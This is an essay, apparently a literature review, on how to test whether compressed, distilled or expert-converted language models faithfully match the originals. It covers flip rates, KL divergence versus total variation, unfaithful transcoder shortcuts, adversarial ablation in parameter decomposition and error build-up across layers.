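*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a paper on compressed language models, measures "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, so comparing the two models' answers directly is safer. Averages over several benchmarks hide even more, including changes in what Zhao and colleagues' retrained OLMo-7B does well.

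Training a student on a teacher's outputs doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students could make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

The two papers report that student models that agree more with their teachers tend to gain more from distillation, at least in some settings. But in language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance. A student's high score is therefore weak evidence that it copies its teacher closely.

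### Agreement on close calls

Many inputs are so easy that even a poor imitation of the original model will usually get them right. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) focus on inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the answer. They ask whether a trained classifier can be divided into smaller parts that preserve its decisions, and they set two requirements.

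The parts together must agree with the original model on inputs where the two highest class scores are close. Lee and colleagues take the 20% of test inputs with the smallest gap between these scores and accept disagreement on at most 10% of them, after adding an allowance for sampling error.

The parts must also differ from each other. If Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the sets of units that two parts use, their overlap is

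|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

This can be at most 0.5, and each part must leave out at least 30% of the units. Otherwise, someone could copy the whole network once for every class and get perfect agreement.

Lee and colleagues built one part per class by freezing the trained weights and learning a mask that selects which half of the units to keep. The converted model predicts the class whose part gives the highest score. To train the masks, they added artificial inputs close to the decision boundary. They made these by altering an input until the model's prediction changed, then repeatedly halving the gap between two versions with different predictions.

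The table shows their results for BERT-small, a language model, on two text classification tasks. Wanda is an existing pruning method that removes individual weights.

| Task | Method | Disagreement on close calls | Largest overlap between parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, 14 classes | Learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Passed |
| AG News, 4 classes | Learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | Failed |
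| DBPedia, 14 classes | Wanda | 1.0% | 0.99 | Failed |

Wanda preserved the decisions best, but its 14 parts were nearly identical. Two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The masks either changed too many decisions or made the parts overlap almost completely.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries when divided into modules, while vision models often don't. Their evidence for the language claim is that one small model passed the test on one of two tasks. DeiT, a vision model, is also a transformer, so the type of data may matter more than the architecture.

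The overlap limit is also easy to meet. Two random masks that each keep half the units share a quarter of all units and together cover three-quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The successful parts overlapped slightly more than that, so the result doesn't show that BERT has naturally separate parts for different classes. The parts also aren't experts in the usual sense, because all 14 run on every input.

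### What an average KL divergence hides

KL divergence captures changes in a model's confidence even when its top choice stays the same, but papers usually average it over many tokens, which makes the number hard to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared average KL with the share of tokens where the model's top choice changed. The study used 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. None were conversions into experts, but average KL is hard to interpret for any pair of models.

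If a small disturbance shifts the token scores in proportion to ε, the gap between the top two tokens also shifts in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². The number of times the model's top token changes therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, so averaging KL before taking the root can give a misleading estimate of that number.

For example, one copy might have a KL of 0.0025 on every token, while another has a KL of 0.25 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Both have the same average KL, but the average square root of KL is 0.05 for the first copy and 0.005 for the second (0.5 on 1% of tokens). We would therefore expect the first copy to change about ten times as many choices.

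In Felicio's data, the share of top choices that changed, divided by the square root of KL, ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At those ratios, the KL of 0.12 that Shan and colleagues report for SPRI could mean that 5% to 20% of top choices change.

Total variation is a better measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives two words 60% and 40% and the copy gives them 45% and 55%, the total variation is 0.15. Felicio found that the share of changed choices was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. The comparisons across different models and texts included only pairs whose shares of changed choices differed by at least 10%. In these pairs, choosing the copy with fewer changed choices by KL gave the wrong answer in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

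### A small error in every layer

If the two models match at every layer, and not only in their final answers, they are less likely to be using different calculations. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes an analogy with two sorting programs, which probably use the same algorithm if their memory matches after every step.

But a transcoder can still imitate a single layer by a different mechanism. Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, using

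|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same vector, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a unit that detected this vector and produced the whole output for it. This lowered the sparsity penalty because one unit was active instead of three, but the original layer has no such unit.

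Both layers give the right output for the repeated vector, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the difference between them, but a small change to the input does. Suppose the new unit adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and no other unit is active. For the input (1, 1, 1), the new layer outputs (1, 1, 1), as it should. For (0.9, 1, 1), it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1).

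Olah proposes fixing this by matching the two layers' Jacobians as well as their outputs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss removed the memorising unit in this example, though some of the other units still didn't quite match the original's. In real models, Olah wouldn't aim for a perfect match, because superposition probably adds small interfering effects that an explanation should leave out. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

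### Unfamiliar inputs

A conversion that relies on a shortcut may fail when the data changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using simplified versions of small transformers. They trained two-layer models on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket.

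The second attention layer finds the matching opening bracket by comparing query and key vectors. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to simplify these vectors in two ways. One method kept only the few directions that accounted for most of the variation, and the other replaced each vector with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centres. The researchers then compared each simplified model's predictions with the original's.

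With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

A third simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

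They repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character in Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified and original models agreed consistently less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Among the characters in these words that the original predicted correctly, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

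One possible explanation is that the simplifications keep whatever varies most in the sample data, and a feature that varies little there can still be essential for other text. Converting a network into experts carries a similar risk. Pei and colleagues, for instance, chose their experts using eight passages from Wikipedia.

Friedman and colleagues studied attention, not feed-forward layers, and changed only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps. No later study appears to have repeated their test on a network converted into experts.

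### Changing matching parts

Agreement on every possible input still doesn't prove that two models work the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer works out the two XORs, and its second layer combines them.

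The researchers imitated this network with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can write to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 combinations of inputs, but its second-layer units never activated. Instead, its first-layer units had learned a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Blocking the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but the imitation doesn't use that connection.

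The training loss encourages this shortcut, because letting an active unit write to another layer adds much less to the loss than activating a second unit. The researchers found signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units as later layers. Transcoders that write only to their own layer did not show this imbalance. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

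A commenter on the LessWrong version of the study suggested testing the two networks on inputs other than true and false, which might reveal the difference. The commenter cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

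A stronger test is to change a part of the converted model, make the corresponding change in the original and compare the effects. This requires knowing which parts correspond. When the original network is split into modules, every neuron has an obvious counterpart, but a student trained from scratch needs a learned translation, such as a bridge. For transcoders, software such as *circuit-tracer* lets researchers set a unit to any value and see how the model's output changes.

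Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't affect the model's behavior.

### Why removing many parts at once can mislead

Removing several parts together and checking that the output stays the same is a common way to show that they are unnecessary, but it can miss parts that matter because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Pruning can remove thousands of parts at once, and Drori found in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the remaining circuits may not be ones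 the full model uses.

Research on parameter decomposition has produced a stricter test. Parameter decomposition methods write a network's weights as a sum of many simple components, only a few of which should matter for any given input. An early version, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), keeps the components that seem most important for an input and trains them to reproduce the original output, so it tests only one combination of components per input, with all the others removed.

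Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, remove random amounts of the supposedly unimportant components instead. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component, and the method multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training requires the output to stay the same for whatever random strengths come up. In the example with 5 and −5, the two components would usually no longer cancel, so the method would have to count both as important. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this only on toy models.

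The stricter test also rules out cheating with components that amount to a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that reproduces the right output, and label all the others unimportant for that example. Removing all the others together would leave the output correct, but leaving a random selection of them switched on would interfere with it and expose the problem.

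Choosing at random which components to keep can still miss rare failures. If 20 components cause trouble only in one particular combination, a random choice has about a one in a million chance of finding it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore add an adversarial search, which adjusts the strengths of the unimportant components step by step to do as much damage as possible.

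They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 components in use, an average of 205 mattered for each token. The original's next-token loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with the unimportant components set to random strengths, and to 2.94 with all of them removed. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original had already reached that loss after 12% of its training compute.

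The adversarial search did far more damage, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Components labelled unimportant could therefore still change the output drastically in the right combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think complete robustness is necessary, because an adversary can exploit random interference from otherwise inactive components. They suggest concentrating on the removals people are likely to make.

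The same test would work on a split model. If the skipped experts are irrelevant to a token, switching any of them back on should leave the output unchanged. Bamba and colleagues' results suggest that conversions would often fail this test, since their converted model scored considerably higher when it ran more experts than the router normally picks.

### Errors when every layer changes

In a fully converted model, each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it. If every layer adds an error of size e and multiplies the error it receives by a, the total after L layers can reach

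e(1 + a + a² + … + aᴸ⁻¹)

With 32 layers, this is about 10e if a is 0.9, 32e if a is 1, and 201e if a is 1.1. A small error in each layer therefore doesn't guarantee a small final error.

Training all the converted layers together can reduce the final error, because later layers learn to correct for errors in earlier ones. But a layer that does this no longer computes exactly what its counterpart in the original does, so the converted model can match the original's outputs more closely while following its internal steps less closely.

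When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their model at once, their decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives, but the transcoders then tended to do well only on the objective used to train them. A fair test of a full conversion therefore has to measure both the final predictions and how closely each layer matches the original.

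Errors also build up as a model generates text. Felicio gave both models the same preceding text at every step, so choosing different tokens at one step couldn't affect the next. When each model continues from its own output, a 1% chance of a different choice at each token leaves a 37% chance that 100 tokens come out identical, if the chances are independent.

### Results for each kind of conversion

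A split model passes every test if all its experts run, and an upcycled model passes before further training if its experts are exact copies and their gates sum to one. Both results follow from how the models are built, so we learn little from them about the models people use. The table therefore covers split models that skip some experts and upcycled models that have been trained further. Layer imitation means replacing a single layer with a transcoder or a Mixture of Decoders. "Untested" means that I found no published result.

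| Test | Splitting | Upcycling | Layer imitation | Bridged sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benchmark accuracy | Nearly passed in T5 with ReLU, failed in Llama-2-7B | Failed: further training changes the scores, often for the better | Untested, though next-token loss rose only slightly with a Mixture of Decoders | Untested |
| Agreement on individual inputs | Untested | Untested | Partly passed: a Mixture of Decoders kept seven of eight short continuations in Pythia-410M and four of eight in GPT-2 | Untested |
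| Small KL divergence | Untested, though some methods train on it | Untested: SPRI's figures seem to come from before training | Untested | Untested, though it is part of the training loss |
| Small error inside each layer | Failed with a quarter of the experts running: cosine similarity just before the output layer was at most 0.84 | Untested | Nearly passed: the error was 0.069 in one layer of Gemma2-27B | Untested, though it is part of the training loss |
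| Agreement on unfamiliar inputs | Untested | Untested | Failed on random activations, untested on unfamiliar text | Untested |
| Same response to matching changes | Untested | Untested | Tested for individual behaviours with transcoders, failed in the XOR example | Partly passed, in two hand-picked cases |
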